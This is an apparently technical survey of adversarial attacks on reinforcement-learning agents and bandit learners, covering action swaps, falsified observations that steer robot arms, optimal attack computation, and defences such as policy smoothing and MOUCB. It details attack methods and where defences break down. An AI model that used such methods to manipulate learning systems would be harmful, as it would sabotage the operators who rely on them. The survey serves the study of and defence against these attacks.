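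The permitted set matters at least as much as the planning. If the attacker can also block the reset, the pump stays jammed after its first fast step, and the total falls from 6.32 to 1.2.

An attacker who can replace any action with any other can override every correction the victim makes, so the best attack is the worst policy for that environment. This attacker can always do at least as much damage as one who falsifies observations, because a false observation can only make the victim take actions that its policy already takes in some situation.

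McMahan and colleagues' experiment fits this. Their victim crosses a 10 × 10 grid in at most 20 steps, earning 1 for each step at the goal and losing 20 each time it enters lava. Without an attack, it scores 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored areas, at the top right and bottom left. The best attack on observations lowered the score to −100, and the best attack on actions lowered it to −160. Moving the victim itself lowered the score only to 0, because the victim walked straight out of the lava again. These results come from one hand-made grid, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about attacks in general.

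### What "polynomial" promises

McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute the best attack in polynomial time, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker does not change them. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For the grid, with 100 cells, five moves and three possible rewards, the meta-MDP has about 210,000 states even if the attacker may use all four points, which is few enough for a laptop to handle.

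An attacker who knows neither can learn the best attack by trying changes and watching the results, and the number of samples is polynomial as well. Cui and Yang (2020), in *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game*, give a bound that shows what this can mean in practice. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is:

```
samples  ≈  (number of states × number of actions) / ( (1 − γ)³ × ε² )
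```

Here ε is the acceptable error in the value. They prove the bound for two-player, turn-based games, and it matches the known lower limit for the worst case. With 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 50 million samples, ten times as many as Lee and colleagues' attackers had. With γ = 0.99, it is 50 billion. Many problems are easier than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't predict how well an attacker with a thousand queries will do.

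Cui and Yang also assume a simulator that can start from any state and action, and so does the result that McMahan and colleagues cite for their own sample count. An attacker with a working copy may have such a simulator, but one who can only tamper with a live victim has to wait for the victim to reach each state and risks detection with every trial. Some learning algorithms have polynomial guarantees without a simulator when the task restarts regularly, but an attacker using them on a live victim still risks detection.

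The guarantee is even weaker for neural-network victims, because they usually handle far too many states to list. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each give ten billion states. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that when a problem is described by variables like these instead of by individual states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal policy. Camera images allow even more states, and *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker who falsifies images has to choose among as many possible changes as there are images. An attacker who changes actions has a short list to choose from, such as the 18 moves of an Atari game.

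McMahan and colleagues cover some problems with too many states to list. If the environment and the victim's policy are both linear in a known set of features, so is the meta-MDP, and the difficulty of solving it depends on the number of features. The four sub-steps make this possible, because treating the victim's choice and the environment's response as a single step would multiply two linear functions and give a quadratic one. Neural policies are generally not linear in this sense. The best attack on them still solves a Markov decision process, but an algorithm such as PPO is not guaranteed to find it.

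Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, estimate the victim's worst-case value directly, with a calculation like the one for the pump, and use gradients to search for the most harmful push at each step. This avoids training an attacker, which they consider too resource-intensive for some applications. Their attacker picks its push knowing only the state, while McMahan and colleagues' attacker sees the chosen action first. If the victim chooses at random, seeing the action can make the attack stronger, so a controller that withstands Nie and Fu's attacker may still fail against McMahan's.

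### The defender moves first

A defender who prepares for one known attack invites a different one. McMahan and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best when the attacker knows it and responds as well as possible:

```
choose π to maximise   the victim's value under the attacker's best response to π
```

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which one firm commits to its output before the others. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) lists two requirements: the leader can't go back on its commitment, and the follower sees it before moving. A deployed agent fits the leader's role well, since its policy is fixed and an attacker may have plenty of time to study it. If several responses suit the attacker equally well, McMahan and colleagues assume the attacker picks the one that is worst for the victim.

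On the pump, the victim's best defence is to run slowly. One notch up from "slow" is "normal", so the attacker can't cause a jam and does best to leave the dial alone. The victim then earns 7 with or without an attacker. At normal speed, it earns 10 without an attacker and 6.32 with one. Running slowly therefore loses 3 if there is no attack and gains 0.68 if there is, so it is better on average only if the chance of an attack is above about 81 per cent. If the attacker can also block the reset, running slowly gains 5.8 under attack, and the threshold falls to 34 per cent. If the attacker can turn the dial all the way, no policy helps. McMahan and colleagues accept that their defence may be useless against an attacker this powerful, and say the victim then needs better detection, to shrink the set of changes an attacker can make undetected.

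In their grid, the defence does not lower the victim's score. The victim knows which areas are unmonitored and takes a path between them that happens to be just as short, so it still scores 3 under the strongest attack.

### Why false observations make defence hard

Finding such a policy is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations. No known polynomial-time method solves every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. McMahan and colleagues' proof uses an attacker who must replace each state with one particular observation. If several states share an observation, this attacker is equivalent to a sensor that can't distinguish them. Defending against it means controlling a system through that sensor, and Lusena and colleagues had proved that even a nearly optimal policy for this is NP-hard to find.

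The problem is hard because the victim must choose one action for all the states that look alike, and an action that is right in one may be ruinous in another. The victim therefore can't choose the best action for each state separately. With 20 different observations and five actions, there are about 95 trillion ways to assign an action to each observation. Lusena and colleagues stress that fast methods may still do well on many problems, but no known fast method is guaranteed to do well on all of them.

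A policy that reacts only to the latest observation, called Markovian, may also be too simple. Zhang and colleagues prove that under attacks on observations, a policy that randomizes its actions can beat every deterministic one, and that sometimes no Markovian policy is best from every starting state. Memory helps because earlier observations and actions rule out some of the states the victim might be in. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested a defence that tracks all the states still possible and picks the action with the best worst case among them. On two grids and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from using this rule to choose actions, so training with it and then dropping it to save computation didn't work. On the simpler grid, the rule was also too cautious when there was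 no attacker.

If the victim sees the true state, it can work backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it finds the attacker's best substitute, then picks the action with the best outcome and uses the results for the step before. If the attacker can change only actions, the grid needs 20 × 100 × 5 × 5 = 50,000 such comparisons. Stackelberg problems in games with many states are usually harder. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) cites a proof that they are NP-hard in endless games if the leader may randomise at each stage. Here the two sides take turns, and the attacker sees the chosen action before responding, so randomising doesn't help the victim.

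The result for a fixed number of steps also holds when the attacker has a goal other than lowering the victim's reward. In that case, McMahan and colleagues leave open whether a policy with memory could do better than the Markovian one their method finds.

### A victim that is still learning

None of these results limits how much tampering it takes to corrupt a learner, because how a learner responds to a situation depends on what it has already experienced. McMahan and colleagues can handle a victim with a finite memory by adding that memory to the attacker's state, but the meta-MDP then grows with the number of memories the victim could have. The cart on its three-position track needs at least nine value estimates, one for each position and move. Even if each estimate could take only 100 values, there would be 10^18 possible tables of estimates.

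In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) include the learner's whole table in the attacker's state. Their attacker changes rewards and knows both the environment and the learning algorithm. They don't compute the optimal attack, but they prove bounds for attacks they construct by hand and use deep reinforcement learning to search for better ones. Liu and Lai also call the optimal attack hard to obtain, and instead design simple strategies whose attack cost and loss they can bound.

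## Steering an agent through its observations, with little access to its policy

An attacker who can't change a deployed agent's commands may still be able to falsify its sensor readings. Yamabe and colleagues do this to make the agent behave as the attacker chooses. For example, a robot arm uses its readings to locate a handle, so an attacker who shifts the handle's reported position can lead the arm somewhere else. The victim then chooses the action the attacker wants, whereas Lee and colleagues' attacker changes the action after the victim has chosen it.

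### Turning imitation into an attack

The method, Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA), starts from recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants. With ν for the attacker's rule and ŝ for the false state it reports, each step works as follows:

```
attacker sees the true state s and reports ŝ, drawn from ν(ŝ | s)
victim chooses action a, drawn from π(a | ŝ)

resulting behaviour:   (π∘ν)(a | s) = sum over ŝ of  ν(ŝ | s) × π(a | ŝ)
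attacker's aim:        choose ν to bring π∘ν as close as possible to π†
```

The false state has to stay close to the true one. In the main experiments, the attacker can change each reading by at most 0.3 times its standard deviation.

Imitation learning brings one policy close to another by training it to reproduce demonstrations, without using a reward. The usual algorithms adjust the imitating policy directly, by following gradients through its network. Here that policy is the attacker and the victim combined, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights. Yamabe and colleagues therefore treat the victim as part of the environment, as McMahan and colleagues do, and train the attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires a reward.

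A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the manipulated victim rather than from the demonstrations. The attacker's reward is −log D, which is about 0.1 when D is 0.9 and about 2.3 when D is 0.1. The attacker therefore learns to feed the victim observations that make it behave like the demonstrator.

Yamabe and colleagues prove that the matching problem and the reward problem have the same solution when the discriminator is optimal. Their proof holds the discriminator fixed, but the optimal discriminator changes whenever the attacker does. If the victim already copied the demonstrations perfectly, D would be 0.5 everywhere, and every false reading would earn the same reward. In practice the two networks are trained together, and the attack gets much weaker if their training becomes unbalanced.

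The attacker needs no weights, gradients or reward function, but it has to read and rewrite a running victim's observations throughout its own training. In the no-box version, the attacker can't see the victim's actions, so the discriminator compares pairs of successive states instead.

### Making a robot arm do the opposite of its job

The main test uses Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 39 numbers describing the state and four controlling the arm. Each victim had learned one task, such as opening a window, and the attacker wanted the reverse. Three rival attacks had more to work with:

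- Targeted PGD (projected gradient descent) knows the victim's weights and the target policy. At each step, it adjusts the false reading to bring the victim's next action close to the target's.
- PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues' *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, knows the weights and the reward function of the attacker's task.
- SA-RL knows that reward function but not the weights, and trains an attacker by reinforcement learning.

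The table gives the percentage of 50 episodes in which the arm completed the attacker's task.

| Attacker's task | Targeted PGD | PA-AD | SA-RL | BIA, black-box | BIA, no-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 8 | 82 | 100 | 72 | 74 |
| Open window | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Close drawer | 68 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close tap | 0 | 4 | 68 | 68 | 60 |
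| Open tap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Press handle | 16 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Pull handle | 6 | 70 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Lock door | 4 | 4 | 46 | 50 | 42 |
| Unlock door | 0 | 62 | 68 | 64 | 62 |
| Average | 11 | 39 | 58 | 58 | 55 |

BIA did as well on average as SA-RL when it had access to actions, and only three points worse when it didn't. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this small drop to Meta-World's deterministic physics, which means an action can largely be inferred from the states before and after it. The no-box attacker would probably fall further behind in a noisier environment.

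Targeted PGD performs worst, even though it has access to the victim's weights. It treats each step separately, and often no permitted false reading makes the victim choose the target action immediately. The other attackers learn to plan ahead, so they can first move the arm to a place where the victim is easier to mislead, and this evidently helps more than access to the weights.

The attacks look stronger when measured by reward than by success rate. When the attacker wanted the tap open, the victim under BIA scored 3,031 points, two thirds of what a policy trained for that task scored, but completed the task in only 12 per cent of episodes. No attack ever got the victim to open the drawer. Yamabe and colleagues think the attacks fail on the hardest tasks because the wanted behaviour is too different from anything the victim normally does.

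The attacker used 20 demonstration episodes. In the four window and drawer tasks, four episodes worked almost as well, but a single one did not. The demonstrations came from a policy trained with the reward function of the attacker's task, although BIA is meant to work without that function. A person could instead record the behaviour by steering a similar arm, but the experiments don't test such recordings. The quality of the demonstrations matters because the attacker copies even mediocre ones closely. When the demonstrator earned only 803 points for closing the window, the attack earned 777.

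Copying a demonstrator can also weaken an attack when the victim is already doing what the attacker wants. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make simulated walking robots go fast after they had learned to move at moderate speed. SA-RL beat BIA on two of the three robots. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that BIA upset the robots' balance by pushing them towards the demonstrator's way of moving even when they were already running well.

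Image observations are a more serious obstacle for BIA. On an 8 × 8 maze, it raised the victim's score from 0.44 to 0.94 when the victim received its position as coordinates, but only from 0.37 to 0.48 when it received an image. PA-AD reached 0.92 on the images with the same limit on changes, so suitable false images existed, but BIA failed to find them among the many possible pixel changes.

### Why early steps matter most

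A defender doesn't know which behaviour an attacker will try to impose. Yamabe and colleagues therefore look for a limit on the attacker's gain that holds for every target:

```
( G / (√2 × R_max) )²  ≤  sum over t of  γ^t / (1 − γ) × E[ KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ (π∘ν)(·|s_t) ) ]
```

G is the discounted average extra reward per step that the false observations bring on the attacker's task, and R_max is the largest reward that task can give in one step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the false observation changes the victim's action probabilities, and is zero if they don't change. The states s_t are those the victim visits when nobody is attacking it. The attacker's target appears only on the left, so a defender can shrink the right-hand side without knowing the target.

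The factor γ^t gives early steps the most weight. With γ = 0.99, a change in behaviour at step 100 counts about 37 per cent as much as the same change at the start, and one at step 300 counts about 5 per cent as much. An early change can also send the victim into different states for more of the episode.

The bound is almost useless as a guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, G can't exceed R_max anyway, and at γ = 0.99 the bound improves on this only if the average divergence is below 0.00005. For a single motor command drawn from a normal distribution, that condition allows false readings to shift the command by at most a hundredth of its standard deviation. The weighting also assumes an attacker who discounts the future. An attacker who wants a car to stop at the last crossing of its route cares most about a late step, and the theorem doesn't imply that early observations matter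 most to that attacker. The bound is better read as a hint about where to spend effort, and Yamabe and colleagues say that their defence has no certified guarantee.

### A defence that fades over the episode

Their defence, Time-Discounted Robust Training (TDRT), adds a penalty to the victim's ordinary training:

```
minimise   −(victim's own reward)  +  λ × max over ν of  sum of  γ^t × KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ (π∘ν)(·|s_t) )
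```

The penalty is large when a small change in the observation would greatly change what the victim does. Training therefore produces a smoother policy, which acts similarly in similar states, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. The software computes an upper limit on the damage any permitted false reading could do, rather than searching for the worst one. The defender has to guess how large a change to allow for. Without the factor γ^t, the formula gives SA-PPO, an older method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues that weights smoothness equally throughout the episode.

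Yamabe and colleagues attacked each defended victim in six ways, including random noise, and recorded the strongest result. Averaged over the ten tasks, the rewards were:

| Training | Victim's own task, no attack | Attacker's task, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,545 | 3,229 |
| ATLA-PPO (adversarial training) | 4,543 | 2,849 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO (adversarial training) | 4,082 | 2,453 |
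| SA-PPO (uniform smoothing) | 3,510 | 765 |
| TDRT (time-discounted smoothing) | 4,244 | 1,282 |

Both kinds of smoothing work far better than adversarial training, and TDRT reduces the victim's normal performance much less than SA-PPO does. Yamabe and colleagues report an average improvement over SA-PPO of 28.2 per cent across the ten tasks, but two tasks account for most of that, and the average on the other eight is 13 per cent.

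In one of those two tasks, the attacker wants the drawer closed. There, the victim's normal reward was nearly twice as high with TDRT as with SA-PPO, but TDRT gave no protection. The strongest attack earned 4,860 points against it, compared with 4 against SA-PPO. Raising SA-PPO's λ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the attacker's reward from 4,809 to 5, but also cut the victim's own from 4,129 to 2,183. On this task, no setting of either method produced a victim that both performed well and resisted the attack.

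The handle-pressing result is doubtful too. The summary gives 1,928 for the strongest attack on TDRT, but the full results list 4,067 for SA-RL. Either one of these numbers is wrong or the defence failed on a second task. On the remaining eight tasks, TDRT resisted about as well as SA-PPO. It also trains fairly quickly, taking 4.5 hours on the window-closing task, compared with 2.2 for an undefended victim and 7.8 for ATLA-PPO.

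### Why adversarial training fails here

ATLA-PPO alternates between training the victim and training an attacker that tries to lower the victim's reward. This defense barely reduced the attacks' average success and made both tap tasks easier for the attacker. When the attacker's goal was to have the tap open, the strongest attack scored 3,031 points against an undefended victim and 4,383 against one trained with ATLA-PPO.

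Yamabe and colleagues explain that such training protects only against the attack the defender anticipated, and the defender can't anticipate an unknown goal. Training that protects the agent's reward can also fail to stop attacks that hardly affect that reward, such as the detour past a shop.

That second point can't explain the Meta-World results, though. An arm that is made to close a window fails at the task of opening it, so a victim that kept its full reward under every permitted change would have resisted these attacks too. The victims had evidently learned to withstand the attackers they trained against, but not to keep their reward under other attacks. Smoothing doesn't depend on which attacker the victim trained against, because it limits the victim's response to any small change in its observations.

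### How much access other attacks need

BIA requires an intermediate level of access to the victim. *RAT*, by Bai and colleagues, requires the victim's weights, but the attacker can specify the target behaviour by having a judge compare pairs of short clips and choose the one closer to what the attacker wants. RAT learns a reward function from these choices and trains an "intention policy" to earn a high reward. The attacker then uses gradients through the victim's network to bring the victim's actions close to the intention policy's, with extra weight on the states that matter most to success.

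RAT suits behaviour that is hard to write down as a reward or to demonstrate. For example, Bai and colleagues used it to make a simulated two-legged walker balance on one foot. On four Meta-World tasks, it made a robot arm do the opposite of its job in 92 to 99 per cent of episodes. These figures can't be compared directly with BIA's, because the victims learned with a different algorithm. SA-RL made the arm close the tap in 7 per cent of episodes in Bai and colleagues' tests and 68 per cent in Yamabe and colleagues', even though it had the true reward function in both. RAT's judge was also a program that always answered correctly. Human judges make mistakes, and Yamabe and colleagues say that the method usually needs thousands of their answers.

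Bai and colleagues also used RAT for adversarial training. The victim's average reward under attack was higher than with ATLA-PPO on three of four tasks and lower on the fourth. A defender who can guess the attacker's goal may therefore benefit from training against it.

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with images that BIA could not solve. A picture of 84 × 84 pixels in three colours contains 21,168 numbers, too many for an attacker to explore by trial and error. The attacker trains a "shadow" network to predict how much reward the victim will earn from an altered image, then uses that network's gradients to find harmful changes. A learned model of the environment generates some of the experience used for training.

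On simulated robots, SEBA needed 800,000 victim queries and 160,000 steps in the environment. Two earlier attacks, including PA-AD, needed about four million of each. Without its learned model, SEBA needs 800,000 environment steps and the same number of victim queries. After training, the attack makes no further queries.

SEBA mostly lowers the victim's reward, and it has to observe that reward to learn how. A targeted version pushed one chosen motor command into a narrow range in 91 to 99 per cent of attempts. This is precise control of a single motor, but it falls far short of making the robot carry out a different task.

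The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* starts from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour (6,000 steps in the simpler simulated tasks). The attacker also runs its own policy for 12,000 steps in a matching environment and trains a network to distinguish the states this policy visits from the recorded ones. The attacker treats states unlike the recorded ones as probably unsafe. During the attack, the attacker searches for a false observation that would lead its own policy into such a state, then passes that observation to the victim, hoping the victim will react the same way.

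| Attack | Access to the victim during training | What else the attacker needs | Reported training effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | Observations, with or without actions | Demonstrations of the wanted behaviour | About 6 hours on one graphics processor; no query count |
| RAT | Weights | Judgements on pairs of clips | No query count |
| SEBA, simulated robots | Actions in response to altered images | The victim's reward | 800,000 queries; 160,000 environment steps |
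| SEBA, Atari games | Same | Same | 400,000 queries; 80,000 environment steps |
| Demonstration-guided attack | None | 20 safe episodes; a matching environment with its reward | No queries; 12,000 environment steps |

The surrogate was often close enough for the attack to work. In one driving task, the number of safety violations per episode rose from 1.14 to 124.80. Recordings of another safe policy for the same task typically worked about as well as recordings of the victim. On a small physical robot, the attack drove the victim off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, while random changes of the same size never did. The attacker altered the robot's processed camera data inside the software, which is easier than deceiving the camera itself. In 3 of 15 simulated conditions, the attack did no better than random changes. It also aims only to cause violations, not to impose a particular behaviour.

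These experiments also independently support smoothing. In the same driving task, the best smoothed victim cut violations from 96.8 per episode to 0.8, at a smaller attack budget, while adversarial training left them at 65 or more. In a simulated drone task, adversarial training made the attack more damaging. Smoothing stopped all violations there, but the drone earned only about half its normal reward.

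## Swapped choices in a bandit problem, and a learner that resists them

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the learner doesn't know. For a news site, the arms could be articles and the reward a reader's click. A swapped action changes only one reward, which makes the damage easier to calculate than in a problem with states.

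A learner that always pulls the arm with the best average so far can get stuck after an unlucky start. The widely used Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm avoids this with a bonus for uncertainty. It pulls every arm once, then always picks the arm with the highest score:

```
score of arm i  =  average reward recorded for arm i  +  3σ × √( log t / N_i )
```

Here t is the current round, N_i is the number of times the learner has pulled arm i, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. With σ = 0.1, in round 10,000, an arm with 10 pulls gets a bonus of 0.29 and one with 1,000 pulls gets 0.03. UCB stops pulling an inferior arm once its bonus is smaller than the gap between its average and the best arm's, which takes about 9σ² log T / gap² pulls in T rounds. Because log t keeps growing, UCB occasionally returns to a neglected arm, but less and less often.

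### An attacker who knows the averages

Suppose that arms A, B and C give average rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker wants the learner to pull B. Whenever the learner picks A, the attacker secretly switches the choice to C. Liu and Lai call this the oracle attack, because the attacker has to know which arm is worst.

| Arm | True average | What the learner sees if the target is B | What the learner sees if the target is C |
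|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the attacker targets B, B now looks better than the other arms by 0.3. At σ = 0.1, UCB pulls A and C about 16 times each in ten million rounds, and only the pulls of A need a swap. About 16 swaps therefore reduce the learner's reward by 0.4 per round, or four million in total. If the run were a thousand times longer, the attacker would need about seven more swaps.

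The idea of swapping a learner's choices comes from attacks on rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studied an attacker who lowers the reward whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target. In a test with two arms and ten million rounds, UCB pulled the worse arm in all but two rounds under attack, but only 156 times without one. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) described an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the learner uses, with a total change to the rewards that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. An attacker who can only swap actions has to find a real arm that is worse than the target.

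### Finding the worst arm while attacking

Liu and Lai's black-box attacker knows the noise level σ but none of the arms' average rewards. Unlike the learner, it knows which arm produced each reward. When it turns a pull of A into a pull of C, the learner records the reward under A and the attacker records it under C, so only the attacker's estimates stay correct.

Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker substitutes the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound (LCB):

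```
substitute  =  the arm i with the smallest value of   m_i − CB(n_i)

CB(n)  =  √( (2σ² / n) × log( π² K n² / (3δ) ) )
```

Here m_i is the attacker's own average for arm i, n_i is the number of rewards that arm has actually produced, and δ is a small allowance for error. This rule reverses UCB. An arm with few samples has a low bound, so the attacker tries it and keeps it as the substitute only if its rewards turn out to be low.

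With three arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the margin CB after a single sample is 0.33. If the first three rewards equal the true averages, the bounds are 0.57 for A, 0.17 for B and −0.13 for C, and the attacker starts with the right arm. An unlucky first sample could make the attacker start with the wrong arm, but more samples would correct the mistake.

The rule uses only the learner's choices and the rewards, so an attacker could apply it to other algorithms, though the proof covers only UCB. It also works with several target arms, if the worst arm is not one of them. Liu and Lai later extended the approach to learners with states. Yang and colleagues mention another extension to bandits whose rewards depend on features of the situation.

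### Why the cost is logarithmic

The proof first bounds the attacker's mistakes. With high probability, the attacker substitutes an arm j other than the worst at most (8σ² / gap_j²) × log(π²KT² / (3δ)) times, where gap_j is the difference between that arm's average and the worst arm's. For B in the example, the bound is about 33 times in ten million rounds. Almost all substitutions therefore go to the worst arm, so the learner's average for every non-target arm falls towards the worst arm's, while the target's average stays correct. UCB then picks a non-target arm only while that arm's bonus covers the difference between its average and the target's, which limits each non-target arm to a logarithmic number of pulls.

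Liu and Lai simplify the resulting limit on the attack cost to this order of growth:

```
K × (σ² / Δ²) × log T × ( K + S + √(K × S) )

Δ = target's average − worst arm's average
S = sum of Δ / gap_j over all arms except the worst
```

The attacker has to swap more choices as the noise grows relative to Δ, because the learner then needs more pulls to detect that the target looks better. Adding arms also increases the number of swaps, since the attacker has to steer the learner away from each one.

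S is large when some arm is almost as bad as the worst one, because the attacker then takes longer to tell the two apart. This part of the bound is too pessimistic. If a fourth arm gave a reward of 0.21, S would rise from 1.4 to 31, but an attacker who mistook that arm for C would lose only 0.01 of its 0.3 advantage.

The full bound is also loose in practice. Liu and Lai tested the attack on ten arms over ten million rounds, with a mean reward of 0.2 for the target arm and 0.1 for the worst arm. At σ = 0.5, the noisiest setting, their theorem gives a bound of about 680,000 attacks, but they measured no more than about 30,000, or 0.3 per cent of the rounds. The simple estimate of 9σ² log T / Δ² pulls for each non-target arm is much closer, with a total of 33,000.

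### Why the worst arm is hard to promote

If the target is C (last column of the table), the attacker can at best produce a tie, as with the cart at position 1. UCB then divides its pulls about evenly among the three arms, and the attacker has to intervene in two thirds of all rounds to maintain the tie.

Liu and Lai, in *Action-Manipulation Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, prove a limit for this case. If the attack cost is at most of order log T, no attack can make UCB pull the worst arm more than

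```
T − (order of T^a) times,   with a below 9 / (64K)
```

The theorem is a weak barrier in practice because its exponent is tiny. With ten arms, a is about 0.014, and T^a at ten million rounds is about 1.25. Ignoring constants, the theorem guarantees hardly more than one pull of another arm in the whole run. T^a doesn't overtake log T until about 10^187 rounds. So in any realistic run, the theorem doesn't rule out an attacker promoting the worst arm as thoroughly as any other.

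The journal version relaxes the condition to a ≤ 1, and its proof is meant to show that the learner pulls other arms in a fixed share of rounds. But one step of the proof only limits pulls of the worst arm to order (log T)^(64K/9). With ten arms, that is roughly (log T)^71, which again exceeds T until about 10^187 rounds.

An attacker who wants the learner to favor arm C has to make C look better than the other arms, and the only way is to redirect some of the learner's pulls of C to arm A. But each swap changes C's average less as the learner pulls C more often. Liu and Lai calculate that an attacker using this method needs on the order of T^(2/3) swaps, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if it knows all the arms' averages.

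A rough calculation for the three arms shows where the exponent comes from. Let ρ be the lead that C needs over the others:

```
swaps from C to A, to raise C's average by ρ:       ρ × T / 0.7
swaps from A and B to C, until UCB drops them:      2 × 9σ² × log T / ρ²
```

A larger lead requires more swaps in the first line and fewer in the second. For ten million rounds and σ = 0.1, a lead of about 0.007 minimizes the total. It takes 106,000 swaps to raise C and 53,000 to suppress A and B, or 159,000 in all, compared with about 16 when B was the target. Liu and Lai conclude that no effective attack exists when the target is the worst arm. That is right if an effective attack can use only a logarithmic number of swaps. But 159,000 swaps are only 1.6 per cent of the rounds, and the share shrinks in longer runs, so a persistent attacker with good information might still manage to promote the worst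 arm.

Attackers who plant false data face the same obstacle. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who adds fake records, such as fake reviews, to a learner's history before the learner starts work and can't interfere afterwards. Every fake reward must be valid, such as one to five stars, so the attacker can't push any rival below the bottom of the scale. If the target's true average is well above the bottom, the attack needs on the order of K log T fake records. If it is at or very near the bottom, the number rises to the order of T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3).

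In that case, Zeng and colleagues prove that the most efficient attack must use about two thirds of its records to make the target look good and one third to make its rivals look bad, the same split as in the calculation for C. They tested the attack on film ratings, with a target film that had four stars or more in only 11 of 669 ratings. UCB recommended it in every round after deployment. But the learner started with only five genuine ratings per film and relied on its whole history.

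### A learner that allows for swaps

Liu and Lai's defence, maximum offset UCB (MOUCB), uses the fact that an attacker limited to A swaps can shift the average reward of an arm pulled N times by at most A/N times the gap between the best and worst arms' mean rewards. Adding this amount to each arm's score keeps the learner from underrating the best arm, however the attacker uses its swaps.

The learner doesn't know the distance between the best and worst arms, and the attacker can distort its estimate of that too. MOUCB therefore begins by pulling every arm 2A times. After that many pulls, A swaps can hide at most half of the distance, so doubling the visible distance gives a safe upper limit. From then on, the learner picks the arm with the highest score:

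```
score of arm a  =  average_a + β(N_a) + (2A / N_a) × D

D     =  largest value, over all pairs i and j, of
         average_i − average_j + β(N_i) + β(N_j)
β(N)  =  √( (2σ² K / N) × log( π² N² / (3δ) ) )
```

β allows for ordinary noise, and the last term allows for the attacker. Take the three arms again, with A = 100 swaps (the letter now stands for the limit, so call the arms by their averages). The learner pulls each arm 200 times, and the attacker uses all its swaps to send half the pulls of the 0.9 arm to the 0.2 arm. The best arm's average falls to 0.55, and the visible distance from the worst arm shrinks from 0.7 to 0.35. Ignoring β, the correction is (200 / 200) × 0.35, which brings the best arm's score back to exactly 0.9. The correction shrinks as the learner pulls an arm more often, so it doesn't mislead the learner for long.

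Liu and Lai prove that, with high probability, MOUCB's regret is of order max(log T, A) whatever strategy the attacker uses. If A grows no faster than log T, the regret grows as slowly as UCB's does without an attack. Under the LCB attack, plain UCB's regret grows in proportion to T.

In the test, ten arms gave rewards between 0.1 and 1.0, the target arm gave 0.6, and the attacker could make at most 2,000 swaps. MOUCB was run with an assumed limit of A = 3,000 swaps. Over ten million rounds, it pulled the best arm almost as often as UCB does without an attacker, whether under the LCB attack, the oracle attack or no attack. Plain UCB settled on a worse arm under both attacks. A learner stuck on the target arm earns 0.4 less per round than one that pulls the best arm, or four million less over the run.

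### What the protection costs

MOUCB loses far more reward than plain UCB would without an attacker, although the nearly identical curves do not show this. MOUCB has to make 2AK = 60,000 exploratory pulls before it can use anything it has learned. The ten arms have an average reward of 0.55, so each of these pulls loses 0.45 on average, or about 27,000 in total. Without an attacker, plain UCB would lose only about 40 in the entire run if σ were 0.1, as in Liu and Lai's first experiment.

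The exploratory phase takes up only 0.6 per cent of a ten-million-round run, and losing 27,000 is minor compared with the four million that could be lost otherwise. But the phase is just as long in a shorter run, and it grows with the number of arms, so the defence suits long runs with few arms. A learner with 60,000 rounds would spend all of them exploring, and a site with 1,000 articles and the same A would need six million rounds before it started to favour the popular ones.

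The defender also has to choose A without knowing how determined the attacker is. Liu and Lai describe the choice as a balance between performance and robustness, since a larger A covers more attacks but increases regret. Their guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds A, and their experiments don't include one.

The score formula suggests that an attacker can take over the learner with roughly three times the assumed number of swaps. Suppose the learner with three arms sets A = 100, but the attacker sends every pull of the 0.9 arm to the 0.2 arm. After the first 200 pulls, the best arm's average is 0.2, and only the correction keeps its score competitive. By about 300 pulls, at σ = 0.1, its score has fallen below 0.5, and the learner settles on the 0.5 arm.

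The learner is then unlikely to recover, even if the attack stops. UCB's bonus grows with log t, so it eventually pulls a neglected arm again. MOUCB's β depends only on the number of pulls, so the best arm's score doesn't change while the learner pulls other arms. Overestimating A adds a known amount of exploration at the start, but underestimating it can lose the learner 0.4 in every later round.

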